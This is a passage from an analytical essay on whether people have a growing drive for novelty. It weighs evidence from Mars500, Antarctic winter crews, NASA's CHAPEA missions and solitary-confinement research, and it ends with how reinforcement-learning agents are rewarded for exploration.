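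| Man | Vigour | Unhappiness | Stress | Flattering self-presentation | Main change during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 1 | 0 | 81 | Slept at night and took long daytime naps |
| b | 49 | 10 | 0 | 69 | Lived on a day of about 25 hours |
| c | 77 | 21 | 22 | 56 | No clear disturbance |
| d | 72 | 3 | 1 | 56 | No clear disturbance |
| e | 22 | 50 | 31 | 25 | Reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks |
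| f | 29 | 35 | 32 | 81 | Had insomnia that grew worse |

Man e may simply have been more candid than the others. Men a, b and c reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weekly questionnaires, which is hard to believe of anyone shut in for 17 months. But candour cannot explain all the differences, since man f tended to present himself well and still reported a lot of stress. He also made most of the errors on a test of alertness, which does not rely on self-report.

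More than half of the variation in the men's ratings came from stable differences between them, many of which appeared early. The ratings did not worsen together, as they would have if a drive for novelty grew at a similar rate in everyone, though people may differ in how much novelty they need.

Conflict did not increase with monotony either. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another, and men e and f reported 85 per cent of the total. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the Mars landing, in the most eventful month of the mission, and were less common in the second half than in the first.

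The landing could have been a good test of a novelty drive, because only three of the six men walked on the simulated surface. If the men had been short of novelty, the three who walked should have needed less of it for a while afterwards than the three who stayed behind. But Basner and colleagues left out each man's role to protect his privacy, so readers cannot compare the two groups from the published results.

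### Whether crews do worst in the third quarter

In 1991 Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed that people in isolation feel worst in the third quarter of their stay, however long it is, because they realise at the midpoint that they have as much time left as they have already spent.

A novelty drive would not easily explain a low point in the third quarter of missions of different lengths, because a deficit depends on how long someone has gone without novelty, not on how much time remains. A crew on a four-month mission would reach its third quarter after two months, and the Mars500 crew after more than eight. If both had their low point then, their expectations about the time remaining would be a better explanation. About a third of laboratory volunteers quit whether they had signed up for two days or fourteen, which also supports an explanation based on expectation.

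In Antarctic winters, the effect of the third quarter on mood is hard to separate from the effect of darkness, because the third quarter overlaps with the darkest months. For a crew staying at Concordia from 1 February to 15 November, the third quarter would run from late June to early September. If the sun were absent on the same dates as in 2009, that quarter would have about 46 days of darkness and the quarter before it about 52. Mood should be lowest in late June, near the middle of the stay, if darkness is the cause, and a few weeks later if the third quarter itself is. Monthly questionnaires from a few dozen people can barely detect that difference.

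Mars500 had no seasons, so it is a cleaner test. The table shows the crew's average ratings in each quarter on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Unhappiness | 18.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Tiredness | 23.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Vigour | 49.8 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
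| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |

Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect. Symptoms of depression were slightly more common in the third quarter than at any other time, but they were almost as common in the last quarter, and one man (e) accounted for nearly all of them. Tiredness was highest and vigour lowest in the second quarter.

Mars500 had six crew members, too few to rule out a modest dip in mood in the third quarter. Sandal and colleagues cite several polar studies that found declines in mood or morale around that point, but they call the overall evidence equivocal. Palinkas and Houseal proposed instead that people slowly use up their ability to cope, which would make the end of a stay the hardest part. On average, the Mars500 crew reported the most confusion, fatigue, anger and dejection in the last quarter, but only the rise in confusion was statistically significant,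 and the men's vigour was also highest then.

### Psychological hibernation

Sandal and colleagues studied 27 people from two winter crews at Concordia. Every month the crews filled in questionnaires about their mood, sleep and how they coped with problems. The coping questionnaire covered four strategies: solving the problem, relaxing or finding distractions, avoiding the problem, and telling oneself that things could be worse.

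The researchers expected that by midwinter people would give up on solving problems and avoid them more. Instead, the crews used all four strategies less. They also felt less enthusiastic, interested and alert, but did not report more fear, irritation or distress. Sandal and colleagues suggest that the crews had entered a kind of psychological hibernation, a state of low energy and flat emotion that may help people get through a long winter.

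Sandal and colleagues point to a similar change in Mars500. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) tracked the six men's personal values, or broad goals in life. According to Sandal and colleagues' summary, the men reported less need for stimulation around the third quarter of the mission and had less to do with one another.

This is the closest research on crews comes to showing that the need for novelty itself declines, as the adaptation account predicts. But a man who says he values excitement less may want it just as much. He may play down its importance to avoid disappointment when he has no chance of getting it.

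The Concordia results also have a simpler explanation. Midwinter may just be a quiet time with little work outdoors, and people who have few problems don't need to do much about them. The mood questionnaire could also have missed boredom, because its ten unpleasant feelings include being scared, guilty and upset, but not being bored or lonely.

If hibernation were a temporary response to winter, it should end as conditions improve, but it ended only in part. From June to October, positive mood tended to rise from month to month (a correlation of 0.40), but problem solving hardly rose (0.04). Some crews do become distressed. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, a study of people who spent a year in Antarctica, found higher scores for depression and anxiety at midwinter than in summer.

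People may not adapt fully to very long confinement, judging by their stress hormones. Marazziti and colleagues report no significant rise in the activity of the body's main stress-hormone system during the 105-day pilot for Mars500, but the men in the 520-day mission had significantly more cortisol in their saliva during isolation. If people simply got used to confinement, the longer mission should have had less effect by its end. However, many kinds of strain affect cortisol, including poor sleep and quarrels, so the rise does not show that the men lacked novelty.

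Some people benefit from a winter in Antarctica. Palinkas followed up United States Navy men who had wintered there and found that they were later hospitalized less often than men who had passed the same screening but served elsewhere. Other winterers report personal growth and better health. These benefits make it unlikely that a winter of monotony usually causes lasting harm, but they may come from achieving something difficult or from close friendships rather than from the monotony itself.

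### How crews make their own variety

Crews work hard to vary their days. Antarctic stations celebrate midwinter on or around 21 June with a feast, home-made presents and greetings to other stations. Robert Falcon Scott's men wrote and illustrated their own newspaper during the dark months. When the temperature at the South Pole falls to about −73°C, some winterers sit in a sauna at about 93°C and then run outside for fun, wearing little more than boots. This is probably more painful than the shocks in the Würzburg experiments.

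Pranks serve a similar purpose. Near the end of almost a year on the International Space Station, the astronaut Scott Kelly put on a gorilla suit that his brother had sent and chased a colleague through the station.

These customs suggest that people want variety even when they have work and company. But feasts and pranks also bring the crew together, and a midwinter party marks how much of the stay has passed. HumRRO's staff found that knowing how much time had passed helped in the dark rooms. The customs would be better evidence of a growing drive if crews put more into them as the months went by, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

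Food is one of the few things that a crew can vary every day. Astronauts often eat less as they tire of the menu, so the first mission of HI-SEAS, a simulation run by the University of Hawaii in a dome on the volcano Mauna Loa, studied food in 2013. Six people spent four months comparing ready-made meals with dishes they cooked from long-lasting ingredients. Boredom with a food is well known and quite specific, so a person who cannot face another plate of pasta may still want fruit. Menu fatigue therefore shows that repetition makes a particular pleasure fade, but not that people have a general need for novelty that a new film could satisfy as well as a new dish.

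Later HI-SEAS crews stayed for up to a year. A 2018 mission ended within days, after a crew member received an electric shock and went to hospital, so its early end is not evidence about boredom.

NASA has since run two 378-day missions in Houston, called CHAPEA, each with four people in a 3D-printed habitat of about 158 square metres. The second ended on 31 October 2026. According to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), the crew had no windows, and messages took up to 22 minutes each way. They went on simulated Marswalks, drove a rover, grew crops and did repairs. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that they had no contact with the outside for two weeks.

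Suzanne Bell, one of the mission's investigators, called it a "sensory deprivation experience" because the crew never went outdoors and saw nobody else. She was using the term loosely, since the crew had plenty to see, hear and do, and one of them received more than 4,000 emails.

The crew's own accounts are consistent with adaptation, or simply with having enough company. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said that on most days she did not feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. James Spicer, the flight engineer, was surprised by how little he missed constant news and social media, even though the crew had much less novelty from outside. He told the others that they had made the year "not a chore, but a joy". NASA also mentions stories and jokes around the kitchen table.

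But the crew were speaking around the end of a mission they were proud of, at NASA, which had selected them, and people rarely complain on such occasions. NASA planned two weeks of tests and interviews after the exit, and the first reports contained no scientific results. If NASA kept track of the crew's requests for news, films and music, those records could help show whether a deficit of novelty grew or the crew adapted. A growing deficit would lead to more requests in the tenth month than in the second, and adaptation would lead to fewer.

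### Changes in the brain

Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of eight of the nine members of a 14-month expedition to the German station Neumayer III; the ninth could not be scanned. Compared with a control group, they had lost an average of about 7 per cent of the volume of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to store new memories and where new nerve cells may form. The expedition members' blood also contained less BDNF, a protein that supports the growth of nerve cells.

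The result has attracted attention because, in rodents, a dull cage reduces the growth of new cells in the same area and a varied one increases it. Monotony could therefore have caused the loss, but stress, poor sleep, lack of sunlight or having few companions could also have caused it, since the expedition members differed from the controls at home in all of these. Eight people are too few to separate the causes. Even if monotony did cause the loss, that would be evidence that people need varied surroundings, not that they have a drive to seek them.

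Recordings of brain activity give a better idea of timing. Weber, Klein and Abeln (2020), in *Shifts in broadband power and alpha peak frequency observed during long-term isolation*, recorded from the scalps of three women and three men in a 120-day simulated Moon mission in 2019. Overall electrical power across a wide range of frequencies fell in all six people during isolation and had recovered a week after they came out. This power tends to fall when nerve cells fire less.

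The power was already lower on day 15 and did not fall further through day 110. This pattern would be expected if activity follows the amount of stimulation available, or if a deficit soon reaches its limit. It is evidence against the idea that the brain's need for input keeps growing during isolation. The initial fall also fits Hebb's theory of arousal.

The finding needs caution because Weber and colleagues compared the crew only with themselves before and after the mission, and the crew's diet, exercise, sleep and air may all have changed on the day they entered isolation. The researchers also expected signs of stronger inhibition in the brain during isolation, but their measure either did not change or moved in the opposite direction.

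### Violence and arson

A few people in Antarctica have done drastic things. The details mostly suggest causes other than an extreme form of the need that made students press a shock button.

In 1984 a doctor at Argentina's Almirante Brown station reportedly burned it down after learning that he would have to stay another winter. The fire forced everyone to evacuate. He seems to have acted because someone else had decided when he could go home, though he may well have dreaded the monotony too. Loss of control explains what he did at least as well as a drive for novelty.

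In 2018 Russian authorities charged an engineer at Bellingshausen station with stabbing a colleague, who survived. Newspapers around the world repeated a story, never confirmed, that the colleague had kept giving away the endings of books, which would have deprived the engineer of one of his last sources of novelty. According to other reports, the colleague had mocked him in the dining room.

The most recent case is from SANAE IV, a South African base about 170 km inland. In March 2025 South African newspapers reported an email in which a member of the winter team accused a colleague of assaulting one person and threatening to kill another, and asked for help. The ministry responsible for the base said that an assault had followed a dispute over a task that required a schedule change, and that the accused man had apologised and agreed to further psychological assessment. The allegations have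 not been tested in a public hearing. The team still had most of its stay ahead, so months of winter monotony cannot have been the cause.

Simulated space missions have had problems too. Basner and colleagues describe a simulation in Moscow in 1999 and 2000 in which one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party, one of the few events that broke the routine.

About a thousand people winter in Antarctica each year, making tens of thousands of winter stays since the fire at Almirante Brown. Very few cases of serious violence or arson are known, though the true number must be higher because station operators have reasons to keep incidents quiet. People with a grudge, a drinking problem or a mental illness also commit violence in places full of novelty. To link such acts to monotony, researchers would need to show that they happen more often at duller stations or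 later in the winter. They would also need to show that the acts are more common than among similar people on ships or oil rigs, where crews are just as crowded but change every few weeks.

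## Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a locked cell, apart from other prisoners, for days, months or years. They usually have none of the advantages of people who winter in Antarctica, who have volunteered, have work to do, and know roughly when they will go home. At any time, roughly 7 per cent of American prisoners are in some form of restrictive housing, according to *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020).

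Prisons use solitary confinement for different purposes. Disciplinary segregation punishes someone for breaking a rule and usually has a time limit. Administrative segregation removes people whom staff consider dangerous or disruptive, often with no fixed end. Protective custody is meant to keep the isolated prisoner safe.

### What a prisoner loses

O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010), in *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, describe life at Colorado State Penitentiary, which then held only men in administrative segregation. Each man had a cell of 80 square feet (about 7.4 square metres) with a narrow window that did not open. Five times a week he could spend an hour alone in a slightly larger room with a pull-up bar. Meals, library books and lessons came to his cell door, and officers put him in full restraints before he went anywhere.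 His release from segregation had no fixed date because it depended on finishing several courses and on staff's assessment of his behaviour. The average stay was two years.

He had lost company, variety, movement, control and a known end date all at once. He still had stimulation, since a security light stayed on all night and other men shouted and banged on their doors. In a 1982 study, Suedfeld and colleagues found that hostile staff may trouble prisoners in solitary as much as the isolation does.

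Solitary confinement is therefore a poor test of the effects of any single loss, even though it is severe. If a prisoner becomes depressed, any of the five losses could be the cause. Studying more prisoners would not help much, because nearly all of them have lost the same things at the same time.

Prisoners sent to solitary also differ from other prisoners beforehand. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, combined five studies and found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 23 per cent higher odds of disciplinary confinement. In an earlier review of all kinds of solitary, the odds were 62 per cent higher. Staff may mistake symptoms for deliberate disobedience, and mentally ill people may find prison rules harder to follow. So a high rate of mental illness in solitary does not show that solitary caused it.

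### Interviews with prisoners

In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian published his observations of 14 prisoners who were suing over the conditions of their confinement. He described distorted perception, disturbed moods, muddled thinking, disturbing thoughts and trouble controlling impulses. He believed these symptoms formed a distinct illness, which people later called SHU syndrome after the "security housing units" of American prisons.

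Grassian reported that the symptoms subsided as soon as prisoners left solitary. This suggests that something about the cell sustained the symptoms. But prisoners who leave regain company, movement and variety together, so the recovery does not show which of these mattered.

The psychologist Craig Haney studied 100 prisoners in a solitary confinement unit and published the results in 2003. The prisoners reported more anxiety, headaches, lethargy, brooding, social withdrawal and irrational anger than national samples of adults, and more often felt close to a breakdown.

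Neither Grassian nor Haney compared his subjects with similar prisoners outside solitary. Grassian's 14 prisoners were also part of a lawsuit that depended on the harm they described, which gave them a reason to notice and report symptoms. Haney's larger group makes it unlikely that the complaints were rare, but he compared prisoners with free people, so his results cannot separate the effects of solitary from those of prison or from problems the prisoners already had.

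### Self-harm and deaths after release

Self-harm and deaths leave records, so researchers can study them in large numbers without relying on questionnaires. The table shows the main results that Luigi and Giguère report.

| Setting | People | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City jails | 134,188 | Self-harm | Solitary as punishment against none | 6.9 times the odds |
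| Louisiana state prisons | 517 | Self-harm | Disciplinary against administrative or protective segregation | 2.0 times the odds |
| North Carolina | 229,274 | Suicide within a year of release | Any time in solitary against none | 1.8 times the risk |
| Denmark | 13,776 | Death by accident, violence or self-harm within five years of release | Any time in solitary against none | 2.3 times the risk |

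The New York researchers adjusted their figure for age, race, mental illness and time in jail. Giguère and colleagues quote a higher figure from the same research, 10.15, which may come from a different analysis.

Some unmeasured trait, such as impulsiveness, might lead people both to break rules and to hurt themselves. To fully explain a sevenfold difference in self-harm, the trait would have to be about seven times as common among people sent to solitary as among the rest. That seems unlikely after the adjustments, so solitary probably increases self-harm. In North Carolina, a trait less than twice as common could explain the difference in suicides. A remaining difference of that size is quite possible, even after adjusting for many things, including mental health treatment.

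People who had been in solitary in North Carolina were also 54 per cent more likely to die by homicide within a year of release. Luigi and colleagues suggest that solitary may put people in danger by making them more violent. But people sent to solitary may already have had more enemies and more dangerous lives, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming solitary.

When Luigi and colleagues combined the North Carolina and Danish studies, the increase in deaths from all causes was not statistically significant, though each study had found a significant increase by itself (24 and 97 per cent). With only two studies whose results differ so much, the method leaves the typical effect very uncertain.

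Self-harm does not show what a prisoner lacks. *Self-harm in prison* (2026) describes it as something people may do when they have no other way to cope with distress. It is also one of the few ways a prisoner can force staff to respond. In a study that Giguère and colleagues reviewed, 40 per cent of 55 prisoners with no earlier mental disorder moved from disciplinary confinement to a psychiatric unit because they had deteriorated, threatened suicide or attempted it. Some may have hoped to get out of confinement this way, which would fit a loss of control over their situation. The study had no comparison group.

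In Louisiana, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement was associated with only 3 per cent higher odds of later self-harm. If these increases compounded, eight stays, or about two years, would raise the odds by 27 per cent. Being in such a cell at all therefore seems to matter more than the total time spent there, which gives little support to the idea that an unmet need for novelty keeps growing. But prisoners who are coping badly may leave for a hospital, which would hide some of the growth.

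### A year in Colorado

The Colorado study was the most serious attempt to follow prisoners over time. O'Keefe and colleagues approached 302 men, and 270 took part. Some went into administrative segregation, while others had faced a hearing for it or been at risk of it but went back to ordinary prisons. The researchers divided both groups into men with and without mental illness, and added a fifth group of disruptive men from a psychiatric prison.

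About every three months for a year, the men filled in tests of anxiety, depression, hostility, psychotic symptoms and several other problems. The researchers expected the segregated men to get worse, and those with mental illness to get worse fastest.

Instead, all five groups improved a little, mostly between the first and second tests, and then stayed about the same. Overall, 20 per cent of the men improved, 7 per cent got worse, and most did not change. The segregated men had more symptoms than the general public from the start, as did every comparison group except the men without mental illness in ordinary prisons.

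Critics objected that the first test came too late. Men awaiting a hearing were usually already in a punishment cell and had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before the test. The comparison men had often been in the same kind of cell. Harm in the first weeks could therefore have raised everyone's scores before the study began. O'Keefe replies in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017) that no better grouping was possible without assigning men at random. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but the study still provides little evidence about the first month of segregation.

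During the year, some segregated men also returned to ordinary prisons, and some comparison men spent time in segregation. This mixing makes any real difference between the groups look smaller.

Other critics doubted that prisoners would admit to symptoms on written tests, since they might fear reprisals. O'Keefe points out that the men reported far more distress than the public does and answered consistently from test to test. She adds that interviews also depend on what prisoners choose to say. These are good answers to the claim that the tests were worthless, although prisoners could still have understated how much they had changed.

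O'Keefe accepts some of the criticism. Officers and clinicians put little effort into their ratings, so the results rest mainly on the prisoners' own answers. The team also recorded mental health crises too loosely and should have checked the men's earlier medical records. She rejects the argument that the crises prove segregation is harmful, because about twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as among the mentally ill men in segregation. But men went to the psychiatric prison because they were very ill, so the comparison does not show that segregation is harmless.

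The corrections department had an interest in the study's outcome. Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement* reports that the department started the project largely because it feared lawsuits. However, the results contradicted the researchers' predictions, and one of their advisers, Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch, called the study "a serious piece of research" while admitting she was surprised.

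Apart from any bias, the study is also difficult to use as a test of a novelty drive because the men's supply of novelty increased during it. Punishment cells had no television. After moving to the penitentiary, a man who behaved could get a television with 20 channels within about a week, and then drawing materials, puzzles and a monthly game of bingo. After three more months of good behaviour, he could get longer visits and more phone calls. The men's steady level of distress is therefore not good evidence that people get used to monotony.

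### Why two reviews reached different conclusions

*Quantitative syntheses of the effects of administrative segregation on inmates' well-being* (Morgan, Gendreau and colleagues, 2016) reported two separate meta-analyses, which statistically combine earlier studies. The harmful effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 standard deviations and were considerably smaller in the better-designed studies. Morgan and colleagues tentatively concluded that segregation may do no more harm than ordinary imprisonment.

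Luigi and colleagues combined five studies of 4,517 people and found that prisoners who had been in solitary had symptoms 0.45 standard deviations worse than other prisoners. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner who had been in solitary would have worse symptoms than about 67 per cent of the others. The figure would be 52 per cent for an effect of 0.06 and 71 per cent for an effect of 0.55.

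The two sets of numbers overlap, so the disagreement is mostly about which studies to trust. According to Luigi and colleagues, the Colorado study supplied 48 to 67 per cent of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms in the 2016 work. They rated it as low-quality evidence, gave it the same weight as other studies, and used only the first three months of its results. Morgan and colleagues put more trust in studies with stronger designs, where the effects were smaller.

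Following the same people over time is the best way to rule out differences that existed before solitary, and O'Keefe and colleagues did that for a year. But a study that begins after a month in a punishment cell can miss early harm. Luigi and colleagues dismiss publication bias too easily. One of their tests for it was positive, and they answered that it would take 820 studies with no effect to cancel their result. This shows only that the effect is unlikely to be zero, and including unpublished studies could still make the estimate smaller.

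Two other studies followed people over time. In Canada, Zinger and Wichmann tracked prisoners for up to 60 days, and both the segregated men and the others improved. In Denmark, Andersen and colleagues followed people awaiting trial and found that those in ordinary cells became less anxious and depressed while those in solitary did not. Luigi and colleagues argue that failing to improve is itself a harm when other prisoners are recovering from the shock of arrest. That reading of the Danish result is reasonable, but many people left the study within weeks and the groups may have differed at the start.

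Giguère and colleagues looked only at disciplinary confinement. The studies of its effects were too different to combine, and some had as few as ten people in each group. The largest followed 36,360 people in Denmark. Those who had been in disciplinary confinement were more likely to receive mental health care over the next three years than people who had received milder punishments or none. Comparing them with other rule-breakers partly accounts for disruptive prisoners having more problems anyway, though prisons probably reserve solitary for the worst offences.

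On the evidence so far, solitary confinement probably adds a small to moderate amount of distress for the average prisoner and considerably raises the risk of self-harm. A minority may suffer serious damage that the average doesn't show.

### Prisoners who volunteered

From the late 1960s, the Canadian psychologist Paul Gendreau and his colleagues ran experiments with prisoners who volunteered for segregation. The researchers randomly assigned them to segregation or normal prison life, which no one could do with real punishments. The stays lasted up to ten days, and O'Keefe and colleagues summarise the results as showing few harmful effects.

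In 1972 Gendreau and colleagues reported on 20 prisoners, ten of whom spent a week in solitary confinement. The isolated men's brain rhythms slowed, as those of Zubek's volunteers had in the laboratory, and their brains responded sooner to flashes of light. The slower rhythms fit Hebb's theory of arousal, and the faster response fits Schultz's prediction of sharper senses. Neither result shows that the men wanted something new to look at.

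These volunteers lost company, variety and movement, but they kept some control because they had agreed to go in and knew roughly when they would come out. If loss of variety alone made solitary confinement unbearable, they should have suffered more than they apparently did. The results therefore suggest that consent and a known end date matter a good deal.

But a week or so is much shorter than two years, and men who volunteer probably think they can stand it. A stronger test would put volunteers in identical cells, tell half of them the release date, and tell the others only that it would come within two weeks. If the second group did much worse, monotony could not explain the difference.

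### Company and novelty

Tomova and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying the loss of social contact on its own. Forty healthy adults spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another, and looked at pictures in a brain scanner after each. According to Marazziti and colleagues, a midbrain region involved in reward responded to pictures of people after isolation much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting.

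The participants lacked company but had puzzles and other solitary pastimes, which makes boredom a less likely explanation, although a day of puzzles may still be fairly dull. Activity in the midbrain region doesn't by itself identify what someone wants, because the region also responds to things that are merely new. The better evidence is that the response depended on what the person had gone without.

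The cravings for company and for food differed in the brain. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* notes that pictures of people and pictures of food activated different parts of the striatum, a larger reward area. People who were lonely in everyday life also had a weaker midbrain response and reported less craving after isolation. Long-term loneliness may therefore weaken the craving for company that a short period alone produces.

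Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, measured how fast the wish for company grows. Thirty young women each spent three eight-hour days in a comfortable laboratory room. On one day they had meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family, on another meals but no calls, and on the third calls but no food. The room and the pastimes were the same each day.

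On a scale from 0 to 100, the wish for company rose by roughly 30 points over eight hours on the day without calls, and by roughly 12 on the day with calls and meals. The wish for food rose by about 78 points during the fast. Neither loneliness nor hunger increased the other. The women were also more tired and less energetic without company, to about the same degree as without food.

This looks like the growth that a drive for company should produce. But the calls also brought news and surprises, so the day without them had less novelty as well as less company. Stijovic and colleagues kept the surroundings equally novel but could not control for the novelty of conversation.

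There is also some evidence of satiation, at least in animals. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025), mice isolated briefly sought out other mice more than usual, mainly at the start of a test. This decline would be expected if contact were satisfying a need. However, the isolated mice also ate more, so isolation seems to have increased more than one kind of desire.

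Nobody appears to have run a matching study of novelty. According to Marazziti and colleagues, no brain imaging study of prolonged sensory deprivation has directly measured the activity of dopamine, which is closely involved in motivation. The table shows the missing condition.

| | Varied things to do | Nothing new to do |
|---|---|---|
| With company | An ordinary day | The missing study |
| Alone | Tomova's and Stijovic's isolation days | A bare solitary cell |

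In the missing study, people could spend ten hours in a plain room with a quiet friend, repeating a task they already knew, and then look at new patterns, familiar patterns and pictures of people. If people have a craving for novelty separate from their craving for company, the midbrain should respond more strongly to the new patterns than it would after a day of varied activities, while its response to pictures of people should change little. If none of the responses changed, it would be easier to attribute the effects of isolation to loneliness.

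### Books, television and cellmates

Solitary confinement deprives prisoners of both novelty and company, and prisons change how much of each is lost when they allow a television or put two people in a cell. A television or a book provides novelty but no one to talk to, while a cellmate provides company but may have little new to say after months in the same cell.

No one seems to have tested these differences by assigning televisions or cellmates at random. The men in Colorado had books and television and did not deteriorate, which fits the idea that these prevent some harm, but they also had courses, visits and contact with staff. In Louisiana, self-harm was about twice as likely in disciplinary confinement as in other segregation. If the disciplinary cells there were barer, as they were in Colorado, the lack of diversions may have contributed, but so may anger at the punishment.

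There is little evidence on the effects of having a cellmate. A small British study from 2025, *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, found that prisoners in single cells were more likely to harm themselves. This may be partly because staff choose single cells for people who are already disturbed, and partly because a cellmate can call for help or intervene. Some American prisons put two people in a segregation cell, so researchers could compare them with prisoners held alone in the same building. Prisoners may be frightened of a cellmate they did not choose, so the comparison would need to account for fights.

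The COVID-19 pandemic provided a rough test with far more prisoners. *Mixed-methods investigation into the prevalence, patterns and determinants of prisoner self-harm* (2025) reports that prisons in England and Wales stopped visits, classes, most work, gym sessions and general association in 2020. Prisoners everywhere spent much more time in their cells, which might have been expected to increase self-harm sharply.

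In one group of prisoners in a programme for people with personality disorders, self-harm did not fall in the first year of the pandemic but was lower in the second. *Adjudications and self-harm in prisons during COVID-19* (2025) suggests that there may have been less bullying and fewer chances to break rules, and that some prisons had begun to relax their restrictions. Staff may also have missed more cases. The prisoners knew that the restrictions applied to everyone and were not a punishment, which may have made them easier to accept. The result suggests that more hours in a cell do not always produce more harm, but it does not show what long periods completely alone would do.

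### How prisoners spend the time

Many prisoners in solitary try hard to communicate with one another. At Colorado State Penitentiary, men became skilled in sign language and talked through the windows in their cell doors. They passed objects between cells on lines, a practice prisoners call fishing. Some called staff on the intercom just to chat. A man in the exercise room might shout exercises for others to do in their cells, although the rules forbade it. This behavior is consistent with a need for company. It could also reflect a need for novelty, but a man who mainly wanted novelty could have watched television instead.

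Prisoners' fixed routines fit a need for control better than a drive for novelty. A prisoner who does the same exercises at the same hour every day adds repetition to a life that already has too much of it. But he gains a part of the day he has arranged himself and a way to mark time when nobody will tell him how long he has left.

Some prisoners set themselves mental projects. Edith Bone, a translator whom the Hungarian authorities held in solitary for most of the time between 1949 and 1956, recited and translated poetry and took imaginary walks through cities she knew. These projects are perhaps the best sign of a wish for variety, because she did them alone with no audience to please. The McGill students tried something similar and mostly could not keep it up. Bone had far longer to practise and was probably unusual, so her success does not show that most people can learn to supply their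 own novelty.

Prisoners also turn down variety. Many men in Colorado's punishment cells disliked going out unless they had to, because it meant full restraints and gave officers a chance to search their cells. Their reluctance suggests that dignity and control over their belongings sometimes mattered more to them than the novelty of a trip to another room.

Some prisoners do complain of monotony, however. Howard Rutledge, an American officer held captive in North Vietnam, wrote that "there is still no torture worse than years of solitary confinement". In the passage Leach quotes, Rutledge mentions the lack of books and paper, the drab grey and brown of his cell, and months without seeing the moon, grass or flowers. His captors also tortured him and kept him in filth, so his account cannot show how much each hardship contributed to his suffering.

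Leach describes a common sequence in people isolated against their will. In the first one to three weeks they are anxious and restless, and may pace, yell or bang on things. After four to six weeks they often become dejected and passive, stop taking care of their appearance and stare blankly. The early restlessness could come from a need for stimulation, but also from fear, anger or loneliness. In the later stage people demand less, but they don't seem to have adapted by becoming comfortable with less. They may have given up because they have no control over what happens to them.

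Withdrawal can continue after isolation ends. Some prisons move people out of solitary in stages because sudden contact may overwhelm them and make them withdraw again. If they had a simple drive for company, they would be expected to return to other people eagerly, as the mice did. The weaker response that Tomova found in lonely people suggests that the wish for company may fade during long isolation, but nobody has tested this by following the same prisoners from their first hours of isolation to the end of a long sentence.

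In the Colorado study, withdrawal was the only problem that worsened over the year. But among men without mental illness, it worsened in ordinary prisons as well as in segregation, so solitary confinement cannot be the whole explanation.

A few prisoners provoke confrontations. They may refuse to put their hands out for restraints, knowing that officers will then use force. Haney has described prisoners who act out to get a reaction, even a hostile one, from another person. The behaviour resembles pressing the shock button, because the prisoner accepts pain so that something will happen. It also gives him a few minutes of human contact and lets him decide when something happens.

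Confrontations with officers can leave a prisoner with less variety, as well as causing him pain. A Colorado prisoner who broke a serious rule could drop to a lower level of privileges and lose his television, so staying quiet would bring him more novelty over the following months. He might not think that far ahead if he were desperate for something to happen today, or if he were furious at the officers. Researchers could help separate these explanations by checking whether confrontations are less common on days when a prisoner has had a visit, a new book or a choice about his routine. Colorado prisons logged activities outside the cell as well as misconduct, so at least part of that comparison could be made without isolating anyone for the study.

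## Artificial agents in a world with nothing new

Researchers have to infer what a prisoner lacks from his behaviour, but they know why a simple artificial agent seeks new things, because someone wrote the rule that rewards it for finding them. An agent here is a program that acts within an environment, such as a video game. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Rewards that the program generates itself, rather than receives from a task, are known as intrinsic motivation.

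"Curiosity that cannot be satisfied" can mean two things for such an agent. The world may have nothing new left for it to find, or each new thing may be as rewarding as the first, so that no amount of novelty is enough.

In either case, the agent's behavior depends on its reward rule. Some rules give it almost no reason to act in a world with nothing new left. Others keep it in front of a screen of random dots, and a rule based on a growing deficit would give it a reason to leave that grew stronger every hour.

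### Three ways to reward exploration

A game may award points so rarely that an agent trying random actions never earns any. Designers therefore add an exploration bonus for reaching states that are new to the agent or that it predicts badly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the total reward as r = e + i, where e comes from the task and i is the bonus.

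The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

i = β / √n,

where n is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, a state pays 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the 100th and 0.01 on the 10,000th.

In a world where every state has had 10,000 visits, this agent has very little reason to move. If each move uses 0.05 in energy, returning to a state stops being worthwhile after 400 visits, and the agent stays still. The McGill students instead grew more restless.

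But the motive fades only relative to other rewards and penalties. If moving carries no penalty, the agent will still prefer a state with 9,000 visits, which gives a bonus of 0.0105, to one with 10,000. Some designers also rescale the bonus. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary, to keep its size consistent during training. If that estimate shrank as fast as the bonus, the motive would not fade at all.

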